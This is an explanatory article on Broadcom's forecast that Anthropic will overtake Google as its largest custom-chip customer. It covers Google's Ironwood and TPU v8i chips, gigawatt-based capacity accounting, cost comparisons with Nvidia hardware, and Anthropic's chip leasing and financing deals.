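# Broadcom's forecast that Anthropic will overtake Google as its largest custom-chip customer

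## What Broadcom said and what the terms mean

Broadcom is an American company that sells chips and business software. Its chips include custom AI processors, which it calls XPUs and develops with a handful of companies that need them in enormous numbers. Google has worked with Broadcom on these chips for about ten years and has long been the biggest buyer. On 2 September 2026, on the call with analysts that followed Broadcom's quarterly results, chief executive Hock Tan said that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, was "on track to become our largest XPU customer in 2027" and would "sustain that in 2028". Anthropic buys chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help, and Broadcom now supplies them to both companies.

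The wording of the forecast is not in doubt. Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a full transcript on a Taiwanese site for investors, gives it in the same words as two trade-press reports of the call, CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) and Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). The transcript needs care elsewhere. It quotes Tan telling analysts, with great confidence, that "we won't ship $350 billion" of AI chips over two years. CRN's version, "we will ship $350 billion", is almost certainly right, because Tan had just added up two annual forecasts that came to about that sum.

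### What had happened by September, and what had not

A few minutes before the forecast, Tan said Broadcom had delivered Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's AI chip, "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google" during the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes the statement. Tan did not say how much went to each company, so his statement does not show whether Anthropic had already overtaken Google. For the following quarter, he expected faster shipments of Ironwood to Anthropic and high-volume shipments of its successor, the TPU v8i, to Google, again without giving a split.

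Broadcom forecast the change of rank in September, and in early December it is still a forecast. Broadcom's next results are due on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026). They will cover the accounting year that ended on 1 November 2026, so they can't show whether Anthropic is its largest custom-chip customer in 2027.

Tan also didn't say whether "largest" meant the most revenue or the most computing capacity. He used the word straight after listing Anthropic's planned capacity (1 gigawatt in 2026, another 5 in 2027 and a further 10 in 2028), which suggests he meant capacity. But suppliers usually mean revenue when they talk about their largest customer. The two measures rank customers in the same order if they all buy similar equipment at similar prices. Broadcom sells both bare chips and complete cabinets of hardware, however,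 so the rankings can differ if one customer buys chips and another buys cabinets.

Tan also said that the 2028 purchases planned by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, "would make OpenAI our second-largest XPU customer". For 2027 he named only the largest customer. He did not say where Google would rank in 2028, but with Anthropic first and OpenAI second, it can be no higher than third. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked why Google was not taking more if the two AI labs were going to be Broadcom's largest AI customers, given that Google kept saying it was short of supply. In Statementdog's transcript, Tan replied by discussing how Anthropic and OpenAI pay for their hardware and where they will run it. He did not dispute the premise or explain Google's place, though he had said earlier that he expected Google's purchases to grow too.

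### The three companies

Broadcom is based in Palo Alto, California. Many people know it through VMware, the data-centre software business it acquired, and software brought in 30% of its revenue in the summer quarter of 2026. It relies heavily on contract manufacturers to make its chips. According to its *2025 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025), Broadcom contributes a platform of technology and ready-made design elements to custom chips: memory, processor cores, very fast data links, and the packaging that joins the parts into one component.

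Google designs AI chips, runs its own AI models on them and rents out computing through its cloud business. It competes with Anthropic in AI models and also owns the chip design that Anthropic increasingly depends on. Google recently signed a long-term agreement with Broadcom for future generations of the chip.

Anthropic, founded in 2021, is much younger and does not yet have data centres like those of Google or Amazon. Tan said that both Anthropic and OpenAI use other companies' cloud services for now but want to run their own data centres as soon as they can. He first named Anthropic as a Broadcom customer in December 2025, when he identified it as the buyer behind a $10 billion order for Google's chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

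### XPUs, GPUs and TPUs

*Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) notes that most AI work still runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, from Nvidia. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which takes a huge number of simple calculations done at the same time. Neural networks need much the same kind of calculation. Nvidia sells the same GPU to any buyer, and buyers program it for their own tasks.

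An XPU gives up some of that flexibility. Its designers start from the models that one customer wants to run, choose the calculations, memory and connections to suit them, and leave out circuitry that those models would rarely use. If the design succeeds, the customer gets more computing work per dollar and per watt. The customer also takes on a risk, because designing an advanced chip costs a great deal before the first one ships, and only very large volumes can recover that cost. Tan told analysts that an XPU does at least as much work as a GPU at less than half the cost. That figure warrants some caution because Broadcom sells XPUs.

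Broadcom's annual report describes chips of this kind as products built to "individual customers' specifications". Anthropic is a slightly odd XPU customer by that definition, because its chips are built to Google's specifications. OpenAI, by contrast, developed a chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom for its own models, and Meta has its own series called MTIA. When Tan calls Anthropic an XPU customer, he means that it buys this class of product, which does not imply that Broadcom has designed a chip for Claude.

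Google's chip is the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. A tensor is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions, and running a neural network mostly means multiplying such grids together. Google develops some versions of the TPU with Broadcom, and at least one current version, the v8t, with the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek. Broadcom counts every TPU it sells as an XPU. TPUs that Google gets through MediaTek do not count towards Google's rank among Broadcom's customers, so Google could fall in that ranking and still use more TPUs than anyone else.

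### Racks and gigawatts

Data centres mount chips in racks, cabinets that also hold networking, power supply and cooling equipment. Broadcom sells XPUs either as chips or in racks. Customers ask for capacity as chips, Tan said, "or in some cases, even in the form of racks". Broadcom lists both the chips and the racks and systems based on them among its AI semiconductor products. The price of a rack covers a lot of equipment besides the XPUs, which affects any comparison in dollars.

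For large orders the industry has mostly stopped counting chips and counts gigawatts instead. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. "A gigawatt of TPUs" means as many TPUs, with the equipment around them, as would draw that much power when running. (Tan did not spell out on the call how much of the surrounding equipment his own gigawatts include.)

The unit caught on partly because electricity is one of the scarcest things a data centre needs. Tan said that before Broadcom relies on an order, it checks whether the customer has the land, the power and the "shell", meaning the data-centre building before the computers go in. All of these take a long time to arrange, and a customer without them cannot deploy the chips it has ordered.

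Chip counts are also misleading when comparing generations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draw one kilowatt, so a gigawatt powers a million chips. If the next generation draws two kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt powers half a million, and a customer who fills the same gigawatt with newer chips seems to have halved its purchases even though it gets more computing. Tan told the analysts that newer chips cost more each but fewer fit into a gigawatt, so Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt stays fairly stable. If he is right, one can estimate future sales from planned gigawatts without knowing chip prices. Gigawatts are a poor measure of computing power, however, because a gigawatt of newer chips does more work than a gigawatt of older ones.

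### Which 2027?

Broadcom's fiscal year ends on the Sunday closest to 31 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, according to its annual report. Broadcom (2026) gives 1 November 2026 as the end of fiscal 2026 in its filing for the quarter to 1 February. Fiscal 2027 therefore began on 2 November 2026 and, by the same rule, ends on 31 October 2027.

Tan said only "2027" in the forecast about Anthropic, but he probably meant fiscal 2027. He also gave the company's AI revenue outlook for "2027", and chief financial officer Amie Thuener then repeated the figure for "fiscal 2027". Later, when Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon added up the gigawatts Tan had listed for each customer, Tan told him, "we're talking about fiscal years".

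But it isn't conclusive. Tan was mostly describing when customers would deploy hardware, which happens after shipment, sometimes long after. Broadcom would count a TPU it ships in September 2027 toward fiscal 2027 even if Anthropic first switches it on in 2028. Thuener spoke of financing more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI "by the end of 2028", which sounds like a calendar date.

The two-month difference matters in a business that doubles every year. If sales grew smoothly at that pace, a twelve-month period that started two months later would contain about 12% more revenue. The difference also affects when anyone can check the forecast. If the forecast refers to the fiscal year, the year in which Anthropic should come first is already under way, and hardware that Broadcom ships this December counts towards it.

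### The quarter and the outlooks

In its results release of 2 September, Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter, 86% more than a year earlier. AI semiconductor revenue, which covers XPUs and the networking products that connect AI chips to one another, more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion, or 56% of the total. Wheatley mistakenly gives $16.7 billion as the sales of the whole chip division, which sold $20.8 billion, including $4.2 billion of non-AI chips.

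Tan said XPUs accounted for 73% of the AI figure, which works out at about $12.2 billion in three months and leaves about $4.5 billion for networking. Six customers bought the XPUs. Tan described the plans of four (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) to the analysts and did not name the other two. Broadcom does not publish XPU sales by customer, which is why Tan's remark about how its customers rank attracted attention.

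In its written release, Broadcom gave guidance for one quarter ahead of about $34.8 billion in total revenue, including $21.7 billion from AI semiconductors. It gave its longer outlooks and the forecast about Anthropic on the call.

| Fiscal year | Dates | AI semiconductor revenue, outlook of 2 September 2026 | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 November 2025 to 1 November 2026 | $58 billion | $14.5 billion |
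| 2027 | 2 November 2026 to 31 October 2027 | about $115 billion | about $29 billion |
| 2028 | 1 November 2027 to 29 October 2028 | $230 billion | $57.5 billion |

Three months earlier, the company had given a more modest outlook of $56 billion for fiscal 2026 and more than $100 billion for fiscal 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

Reaching $115 billion in fiscal 2027 means doubling the annual total, but the average quarter has to be only about a third higher than the $21.7 billion Broadcom expected for the last quarter of fiscal 2026. Reaching $230 billion would then require the average quarter to double. Tan said that Broadcom had secured the supplies for both years, that demand for 2027 exceeded the outlook, and that the company tried to be conservative with such forecasts.

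These totals include networking as well as XPUs. Tan expected the two to grow equally fast over the next few years. If XPUs kept their 73% share, they would bring in roughly $84 billion in fiscal 2027 and $168 billion in fiscal 2028 across the six customers. Thuener told the analysts that Broadcom does not intend to update the outlook every quarter, so the results on 9 December may not include a new figure for either year.

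## The chips: Ironwood and TPU v8i

Broadcom is supplying Anthropic with Ironwood in 2026 and expects to supply the TPU v8i (Google writes it "TPU 8i") in 2027. Google announced Ironwood in April 2025 and the v8i a year later. Tan described both as optimised for inference, which is running a finished AI model to answer users. Training, which is creating the model, puts different demands on a chip, and Google's newer generation includes a separate chip for it, the v8t.

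### From design to installed rack

Google's engineers settle a TPU's architecture years before anyone can use the chip. They decide which calculations it does in hardware, how much memory it gets and how it connects to neighbouring chips. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes that the company anticipated the growth of inference "several years ago" and designed the new chips with its AI lab, Google DeepMind.

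Broadcom turns the logical architecture of Ironwood and the v8i into a physical layout, positioning billions of transistors and routing the wires between them so that every signal arrives on time. It does this under an arrangement that Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) calls the "turnkey" model. Broadcom has designed seven generations of TPU with Google since 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

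On the September call, Tan listed SerDes first among the ready-made circuit blocks that Broadcom contributes. A SerDes (serializer/deserializer) is the circuit at each end of a fast link. It sends bits that the chip handles side by side down a wire one after another at very high speed, and the SerDes at the far end spreads them out again. TPUs work in groups of hundreds or thousands, so these links greatly affect what the group can do. Tan also listed connections between chips, memory integration, and packaging.

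TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, makes Ironwood on its 3-nanometre process and packages it using a process called CoWoS, as Peddie reports in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*. CoWoS places the processor right beside stacks of memory chips, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on a shared slice of silicon. The silicon carries the thousands of wires that connect them, which are too fine for an ordinary circuit board.

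The memory comes from a few specialised manufacturers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Under the turnkey model, Broadcom buys it and adds a markup that Counterpoint Research estimates at 15–20%. TPU buyers therefore pay Broadcom for a good deal of hardware that it neither designs nor makes.

Four finished Ironwood packages go on a board, and 64 packages fill a rack. According to *TPUv7* (2025), by Patel, Xie and Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in Anthropic's first order Broadcom would sell it about 400,000 Ironwoods directly, in finished racks. The cloud company Fluidstack would then connect the cables, run the new machines hard to expose faulty parts, and carry out the acceptance tests.

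### How a TPU computes

Most of the arithmetic happens in the matrix multiply unit, a square grid of small cells. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, explain the sequence. The chip first loads the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, into the grid and holds them there. The input data streams in from one edge. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum from its neighbour and passes the new sum on. The finished results come out at the far side, without the chip accessing memory in between.

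Ironwood's 256-by-256 grid of cells can do 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle, four times as many as the 128-by-128 grid Google used up to its fifth generation. But the larger grid wastes more work when a model's matrices don't fit it. One step in Meta's Llama 3 8B model uses matrices only 128 wide, so half the cells multiply by zero and the chip can't exceed 50% of its peak speed on that step.

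Each Ironwood package contains two of these processors. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes them as separate chiplets, each with half of the package's HBM. Software treats them as two devices. Each processor holds the data in immediate use in SRAM, a small amount of very fast memory on the processor itself. It has to keep fetching other data from HBM, which is much larger but slower.

### Why serving users takes so much memory

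A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip must reread the model's weights from HBM for every token. Ibarra and colleagues point out that this reading takes most of the time and leaves the matrix units mostly idle.

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each and uses all of them for every token. Ironwood reads at most 7.38 terabytes per second from HBM, so one pass through the weights takes about 13.6 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes two operations per weight, or about 0.04 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. A single user would get at most 74 tokens per second, and the matrix units would be busy about 0.3% of the time.

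Operators get around this by serving many users together, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. In the example, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights only at about 300 simultaneous users. The chip may run out of memory long before that, because it has to store intermediate results for each conversation. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token, and the chip has to read it as well as the weights. The weights of the invented model leave about 92 of Ironwood's 192 gigabytes for these caches. On the v8i, which has 288 gigabytes, they leave 188, so 50% more total memory gives this model about twice as much memory for caches.

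(Real frontier models are larger, and operators spread them over many chips. Many also use only some of their weights for each token. That changes the numbers a lot but leaves memory as the usual bottleneck in writing answers.)

### From Ironwood to the v8i

The table combines Google Cloud's figures for Ironwood with figures from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, by Google Cloud employees Gupta and Mugazambi (2026). A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

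| Per chip, unless stated | Ironwood | TPU v8i | TPU v8t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's design partner | Broadcom | Broadcom | MediaTek |
| Main purpose | training and inference | inference and later stages of training | large-scale training |
| Peak compute, 8-bit numbers | 4.6 petaFLOPS | not listed | not listed |
| Peak compute, 4-bit numbers | no native support | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 12.6 petaFLOPS |
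| HBM | 192 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7.4 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s |
| SRAM on the chip | about 128 MB | 384 MB | 128 MB |
| Largest pod (group of directly linked chips) | 9,216 | 1,152 | 9,600 |
| Power | nearly 10 MW per pod | not listed | not listed |

The v8i's compute figure is more than twice Ironwood's, but it is for 4-bit numbers, while Ironwood's is for 8-bit numbers. A 4-bit number takes half the space of an 8-bit one, and a chip with hardware for it can typically do twice as many calculations per second, though with less precision. If that ratio holds for the v8i, the chip would manage about 5 petaFLOPS on 8-bit numbers, only about 10% more than Ironwood. Customers get the full gain only on models that still work well with 4-bit numbers.

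Google put more of the improvement into memory, with 50% more HBM, 17% more bandwidth and three times the SRAM. It sized the SRAM to hold more of the KV cache on the processor, where reading is fastest.

The network changed too. Ironwood chips are connected in a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so each chip links directly to six neighbours. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. That's fine in training, where chips exchange data mostly with their neighbours. But many current models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, and those parts may be on any of the chips. Google designed a network called Boardfly for the v8i, with four chips to a board, eight boards to a group and 36 groups to a pod. Direct optical links between the groups cut the longest route to seven hops.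 The v8i also has a new circuit for combining partial results from different processors, a step that otherwise keeps them waiting.

Gupta and Mugazambi say that, overall, TPU v8i delivers up to 80% more inference performance per dollar than Ironwood and up to twice the performance per watt. These are Google's own figures, and the 80% applies particularly to large mixture-of-experts models that have to answer quickly.

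### The v8t, made with MediaTek

The v8t has more arithmetic and less memory than the v8i. The v8i has eight stacks of HBM and the v8t has six, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The v8t even has 12% less memory bandwidth than Ironwood, which Google can accept in training because the chip does far more arithmetic for each byte it reads.

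Google also divided the work differently for the v8t. According to Counterpoint Research, Google designs the main processor die itself and buys the HBM directly, while MediaTek provides the die that handles external connections. Buying the memory directly avoids Broadcom's markup on it.

Tan used the v8t to argue that Broadcom's skills are hard to replace. He said Broadcom was already shipping the v8i, even though work on the v8t had begun earlier. He also said Broadcom had consistently brought TPUs to production faster than anyone else, without having to redo a finished design. The v8i's earlier arrival is consistent with Counterpoint Research's expectation in April that v8t production would start in late 2026. But it's weak evidence of the two suppliers' relative skill, because the chips differ and MediaTek was working under a new division of labour.

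Anthropic could use the 5 gigawatts for training as well as for answering users, even though it chose the v8i. Vahdat writes that both chips can run various workloads, and Google also recommends the v8i for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces huge numbers of attempts at a task and learns from the results. Producing those attempts is inference. Ibarra and colleagues report that Anthropic has used its TPUs mainly for training so far.

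### How many Ironwoods make a gigawatt

Google doesn't publish the power draw of a single Ironwood. It does state, in *Ironwood* (2025), that a pod of 9,216 chips spans "nearly 10 MW". Assume that this means 10 megawatts, and that it covers the chips together with their network and host computers but leaves out the building's cooling plant. Each chip's share is then:

10,000 kW ÷ 9,216 chips ≈ 1.09 kW per chip

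A gigawatt is a hundred times 10 megawatts, so it powers a hundred pods:

100 × 9,216 = 921,600 chips, or 14,400 racks of 64

The number of chips per gigawatt depends on where the power is measured. If the gigawatt is the power supplied to the whole site, and cooling and electrical losses add 20% to what the computers draw, the number falls to 768,000. If they add 10%, it is about 838,000. Peddie's figure for Anthropic's first commitment, a million TPUs for over a gigawatt, agrees well with the calculation.

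By this estimate, the gigawatt that Anthropic is deploying in 2026 contains between 750,000 and 950,000 Ironwoods. Google's specifications are not enough to make the same estimate for Anthropic's 5 gigawatts of v8i, because they give that chip's performance per watt only as a ratio to Ironwood's.

### Is the v8i as fast as Nvidia's Vera Rubin?

Tan told analysts that the v8i's performance "is comparable, if not surpasses the Vera Rubin GPU", Nvidia's successor to its Blackwell generation. He didn't name a workload or say whether he was comparing single chips, whole systems, or performance for a given amount of money or power.

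The published specifications for the individual chips don't support him. A separate Tom's Hardware article lists the Rubin GPU at 35 petaFLOPS on 4-bit numbers, with 288 gigabytes of memory and 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The v8i has the same amount of memory, but Rubin has about 3.5 times the compute and 2.6 times the bandwidth. Rubin uses HBM4, a newer and faster kind of memory, while Google stayed with HBM3E.

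Peak figures somewhat overstate Nvidia's advantage. Patel and colleagues report that Blackwell chips reached only 70-something percent of their advertised compute even in tests designed to push them to the limit, and they expect TPUs to come closer to theirs. But if Rubin also reached 70% and the v8i reached 100%, Rubin would still do about 2.4 times as much arithmetic. The v8i could narrow the gap where its large SRAM and short network routes matter most, and it could well match Rubin per dollar.

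Ibarra and colleagues predict that the v8i will be competitive with Nvidia's Rubin racks, mainly because it adds the 4-bit hardware that Ironwood lacks. In November 2026 Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the v8i as "coming soon", so outsiders had had little chance to measure it. Google also offers Vera Rubin to its cloud customers, on the grounds that they have different needs.

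### Do XPUs cost less than half as much?

Tan's claim about cost is easier to test, at least for Ironwood. In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues published the first inference benchmark of the chip by an outside firm. They ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on Ironwood and two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the B200 and the newer B300, using 8-bit numbers on all three. They divided each chip's output by SemiAnalysis's estimate of what it costs to own and run.

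| Speed for each user, and whose costs | Ironwood's cost per token against B200 | Against B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second, outside buyer | 19% lower | 34% lower |
| 20 tokens per second, outside buyer | 34% lower | 49% lower |
| 20 tokens per second, Google itself | 43% lower | 57% lower |

Ironwood is cheaper in every row, but it costs less than half as much only when it is compared with the B300 at a slow speed and at the price Google pays. For an outside buyer such as Anthropic, Ironwood costs almost exactly half as much in the best case.

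The advantage also depends on how operators set up the Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's chips come out ahead when they use 4-bit numbers, though the answers lose some quality. Nvidia also does better when its 72-GPU GB300 racks use one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers. In the middle of the speed range, that setup delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood, even with Ironwood priced at Google's own cost. The software that outsiders use for TPUs couldn't yet split the work well, and Ibarra and colleagues expect the gap to close once it can.

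Google's engineers had tuned that software for the test model, which probably helped Ironwood's score. Anthropic may do better still with its own models, since it employs former Google specialists who write TPU software. Neither effect is quantified, so the table is only a rough guide to what Anthropic pays for its computing.

Patel and colleagues earlier compared the cost of owning and running the hardware, but did not measure its output. They estimated that an Ironwood costs Google about 44% less than Nvidia's GB200 would. For an outside customer renting from Google, they estimated that it costs up to 30% less than the GB200 and 41% less than the GB300. These large savings also fall short of half.

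Tan was probably referring only to what customers pay for the hardware, since he was answering an analyst who had compared Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt with a competitor's much higher figure. The cost of running a chip also includes electricity and the building, which don't get cheaper when the chip does. A customer could therefore pay half as much for the chips and save much less than half overall.

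Nvidia had already responded to the excitement about TPUs in November 2025 with a public statement, which Patel and colleagues summarize as reassurance that it was well ahead of the competition. They think Nvidia has also responded by investing in AI labs instead of cutting its prices. If so, those labs effectively pay less for GPUs than list prices suggest, and switching to TPUs saves them less than it appears to.

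Nvidia's chips also handle models of different shapes better, because they multiply matrices in small pieces. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss can use at most a quarter of Ironwood's matrix units in one of the model's main steps. A cloud company that rents chips to any customer has to worry about that, but Anthropic designs its own models and can choose shapes that use all of the matrix units.

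## How Anthropic came to buy Google's chips from Broadcom

Anthropic rents TPUs from Google Cloud and also leases hardware that Broadcom supplies. The chips are the same, but only the Broadcom hardware counts towards Anthropic's rank among Broadcom's customers, because Broadcom sold the Ironwood chips in Google Cloud to Google.

### Renting from Google Cloud

Google owns the machines, runs the data centre and collects the rent. It also pays Broadcom for the chips and pays for the building and electricity.

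Anthropic disclosed the size of this arrangement in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, which it published in October 2026 and updated in November. The update put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at about $121.3 billion, up from $114.5 billion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic owes at least that much whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as Google delivers it. Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs, so some of the money may go on those rather than Google's own chips.

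### Leasing through Broadcom

More companies are involved when the hardware comes through Broadcom. Anthropic doesn't seem to have bought much hardware outright, although Patel and colleagues described its first Broadcom order as a direct sale. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*), less than 5% of the value of that order. By 30 June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, covering all kinds of infrastructure.

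The first gigawatt of TPUs reportedly belongs to a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to borrow money, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes this structure based on reports published before the deal closed. Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, confirmed in September that the first $35 billion of financing, for one gigawatt, had closed in June.

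Anthropic also leases equipment directly from Broadcom. One of its subsidiaries owes Broadcom quarterly fees under the lease, according to contracts published with Anthropic's prospectus and reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic is the lessee in both arrangements, but in the first, Broadcom is paid by the vehicle that buys its chips, and in the second, by Anthropic.

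Neither Google nor Broadcom appears to run these data centres. Augment lists New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana as the reported locations for the first leased TPUs. Anthropic's prospectus also includes plans for its own sites, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Anthropic has now committed more money to leasing hardware from Broadcom than to using Google's cloud. Its Broadcom leases come to $161.2 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). The gap in computing capacity is probably wider than the gap in dollars, because a cloud price includes the building, power and staff, while an equipment lease normally doesn't.

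### What Google earns on a chip that Broadcom supplies

The three companies haven't published what Google gets when Anthropic buys the chips from Broadcom. Google almost certainly gets something, since it designed the chip and is a party to Broadcom's agreement to supply it. Broadcom might pay Google a fee for each chip or charge Google less for its own TPUs. Anthropic might pay Google for software and support. These are guesses, and the amounts are unknown.

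The filings disclose few details. When Broadcom announced the three-way agreement in April 2026, it gave no dollar figures. Anthropic blacked out the prices per pod in the contracts it published, so outsiders can't estimate what might be left over for Google. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its partners had filed in 2026 and found 18 business relationships, only four of which both sides had named: those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-centre company Nscale.

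Google has reasons besides any fee to allow these sales. It owns shares in Anthropic, so it benefits if more computing capacity helps Anthropic grow. It gives up the rent it could have charged for the same chips in its own cloud, but it doesn't have to buy the machines or find electricity for them.

### The first $21 billion

Broadcom told investors in September 2025 that an unnamed customer had placed a $10 billion order. In December, Tan identified the customer as Anthropic and said the order was for Ironwood racks, as CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* reports. He said Anthropic placed the order in Broadcom's fiscal third quarter, which ended in early August. That was more than two months before Anthropic announced, in October 2025, an agreement with Google for up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity.

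Patel and colleagues included the 400,000 chips from Broadcom in that million, which leaves up to 600,000 for Google Cloud. Tan disclosed in December that Anthropic had ordered another $11 billion of hardware for delivery in late 2026.

The two orders together roughly match the gigawatt of Ironwood that Broadcom says it is deploying for Anthropic in 2026. If $10 billion buys 400,000 chips, the combined $21 billion buys 840,000. Those chips would draw about 0.9 gigawatts at the 1.09 kilowatts per chip estimated from Google's figures, or 1.0 to 1.1 gigawatts including cooling.

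But 840,000 chips from Broadcom and 600,000 from Google Cloud add up to 1.44 million, well over the ceiling announced in October. Either the second order came on top of that agreement or Google Cloud is providing fewer chips than Patel and colleagues expected. Tom's Hardware attributes the 2026 gigawatt to the Google Cloud agreement, while Tan describes a gigawatt that Broadcom is providing, so adding the two could count some of the same machines twice.

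### Is it 3.5 gigawatts or 5?

On 6 April 2026 Broadcom disclosed a much larger deal in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator. Anthropic would get access through Broadcom to about 3.5 gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity, beginning in 2027. This was part of the "multiple gigawatts" that Anthropic had committed to, and Verdict reports that the rest would come through Google Cloud services. Anthropic (2026) announced the same day that it had signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom. It described the deal as its largest computing commitment so far and said the vast majority of the new capacity would be in the United States.

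Broadcom added that Anthropic's use of the capacity "is dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". It didn't explain whether Anthropic has a right to take less if its business goes badly, or whether it was only warning investors that Anthropic might then be unable to pay. The warning seems more likely. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report on the prospectus. Anthropic is unlikely to have listed a commitment of that size if it could freely withdraw.

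In June, Tan gave a different number, saying that Broadcom had made an agreement in April for Anthropic to access "another five gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs beginning in 2027, according to MarketBeat's transcript. The month, chip type and starting year match the April filing, and "another" refers to the gigawatt for 2026 that he had just mentioned. The 5 gigawatts therefore include the 3.5.

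Adding them would also contradict Broadcom's totals. In September, Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon added up the plans Tan had described and got about 10 gigawatts for all customers in 2027, and Tan accepted that figure. If Anthropic were taking 8.5 gigawatts and OpenAI its planned 1.3, only 0.2 would be left for Google, Meta and two other customers, yet Tan expects to sell Google tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs a year.

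The source of the extra 1.5 gigawatts is less clear. Anthropic may have raised its order after April, or Broadcom may have omitted capacity from its filing that was not yet firm. Tan could also have included TPUs that Anthropic will rent from Google Cloud. Google would be the buyer of those chips, so Anthropic's lead over Google would be smaller than if it bought all 5 gigawatts itself. Tan's September remarks make this less likely, because he listed all 5 gigawatts just before ranking Anthropic as a customer.

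The size of the $125.2 billion five-year lease suggests that it covers the original 3.5 gigawatts from April, and that the other 1.5 of the 5 gigawatts depend on another contract, possibly one still to come. Broadcom and its partners raised $35 billion for the first gigawatt. At that rate, $125.2 billion would cover about 3.6 gigawatts. The $161.2 billion total for Broadcom leases is $36 billion higher than the five-year lease, about enough for one more gigawatt. This comparison is crude, since it sets five years of rent against the money raised to buy hardware, and the chips belong to different generations.

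In June, the 5 gigawatts were to begin in 2027, so deliveries could have continued into later years. By September, Tan expected Anthropic to deploy all 5 gigawatts in 2027.

### Contracts and "line of sight"

| When disclosed | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $10 billion of Ironwood racks | Order with Broadcom |
| October 2025 | Up to a million TPUs, over 1 gigawatt | Agreement with Google, stated as a maximum |
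| December 2025 | A further $11 billion | Order with Broadcom |
| April 2026 | About 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 | Signed agreement; use depends on Anthropic's commercial success |
| June 2026 | 5 gigawatts from 2027, including the 3.5 | Agreement, according to Tan; no filing found for the extra 1.5 |
| September 2026 | A further 10 gigawatts in 2028 | "Clear line of sight" |

"Line of sight" is business jargon for sales that a company expects based on a particular customer's plans, though the customer may not have signed a contract. Tan was more definite in June about customers that had committed. He called OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 a "contractual commitment" and said Broadcom had already received Meta's order for its first gigawatt.

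The 10-gigawatt figure has some basis, though. Statementdog's transcript shows that when an analyst asked whether it included Google's purchases, Tan replied that it was for Anthropic alone. The outlook for 2028 also accounted for available sites and supplies.

Anthropic's expected purchases from Broadcom for 2026 to 2028 total 16 gigawatts, of which 10, all in 2028, have no disclosed contract. Signed agreements therefore support the forecast that Anthropic will be Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027, but the forecast that it will remain so in 2028 depends mostly on deals the companies have yet to announce.

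### From racks to chips

Anthropic's 2025 orders were for racks. In June 2026 Ross Seymore, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, asked whether Broadcom had settled the question of racks and chips. "No rack. It's all chips," Tan replied. Kirsten Spears, then the chief financial officer, added that Broadcom was only in the chip business.

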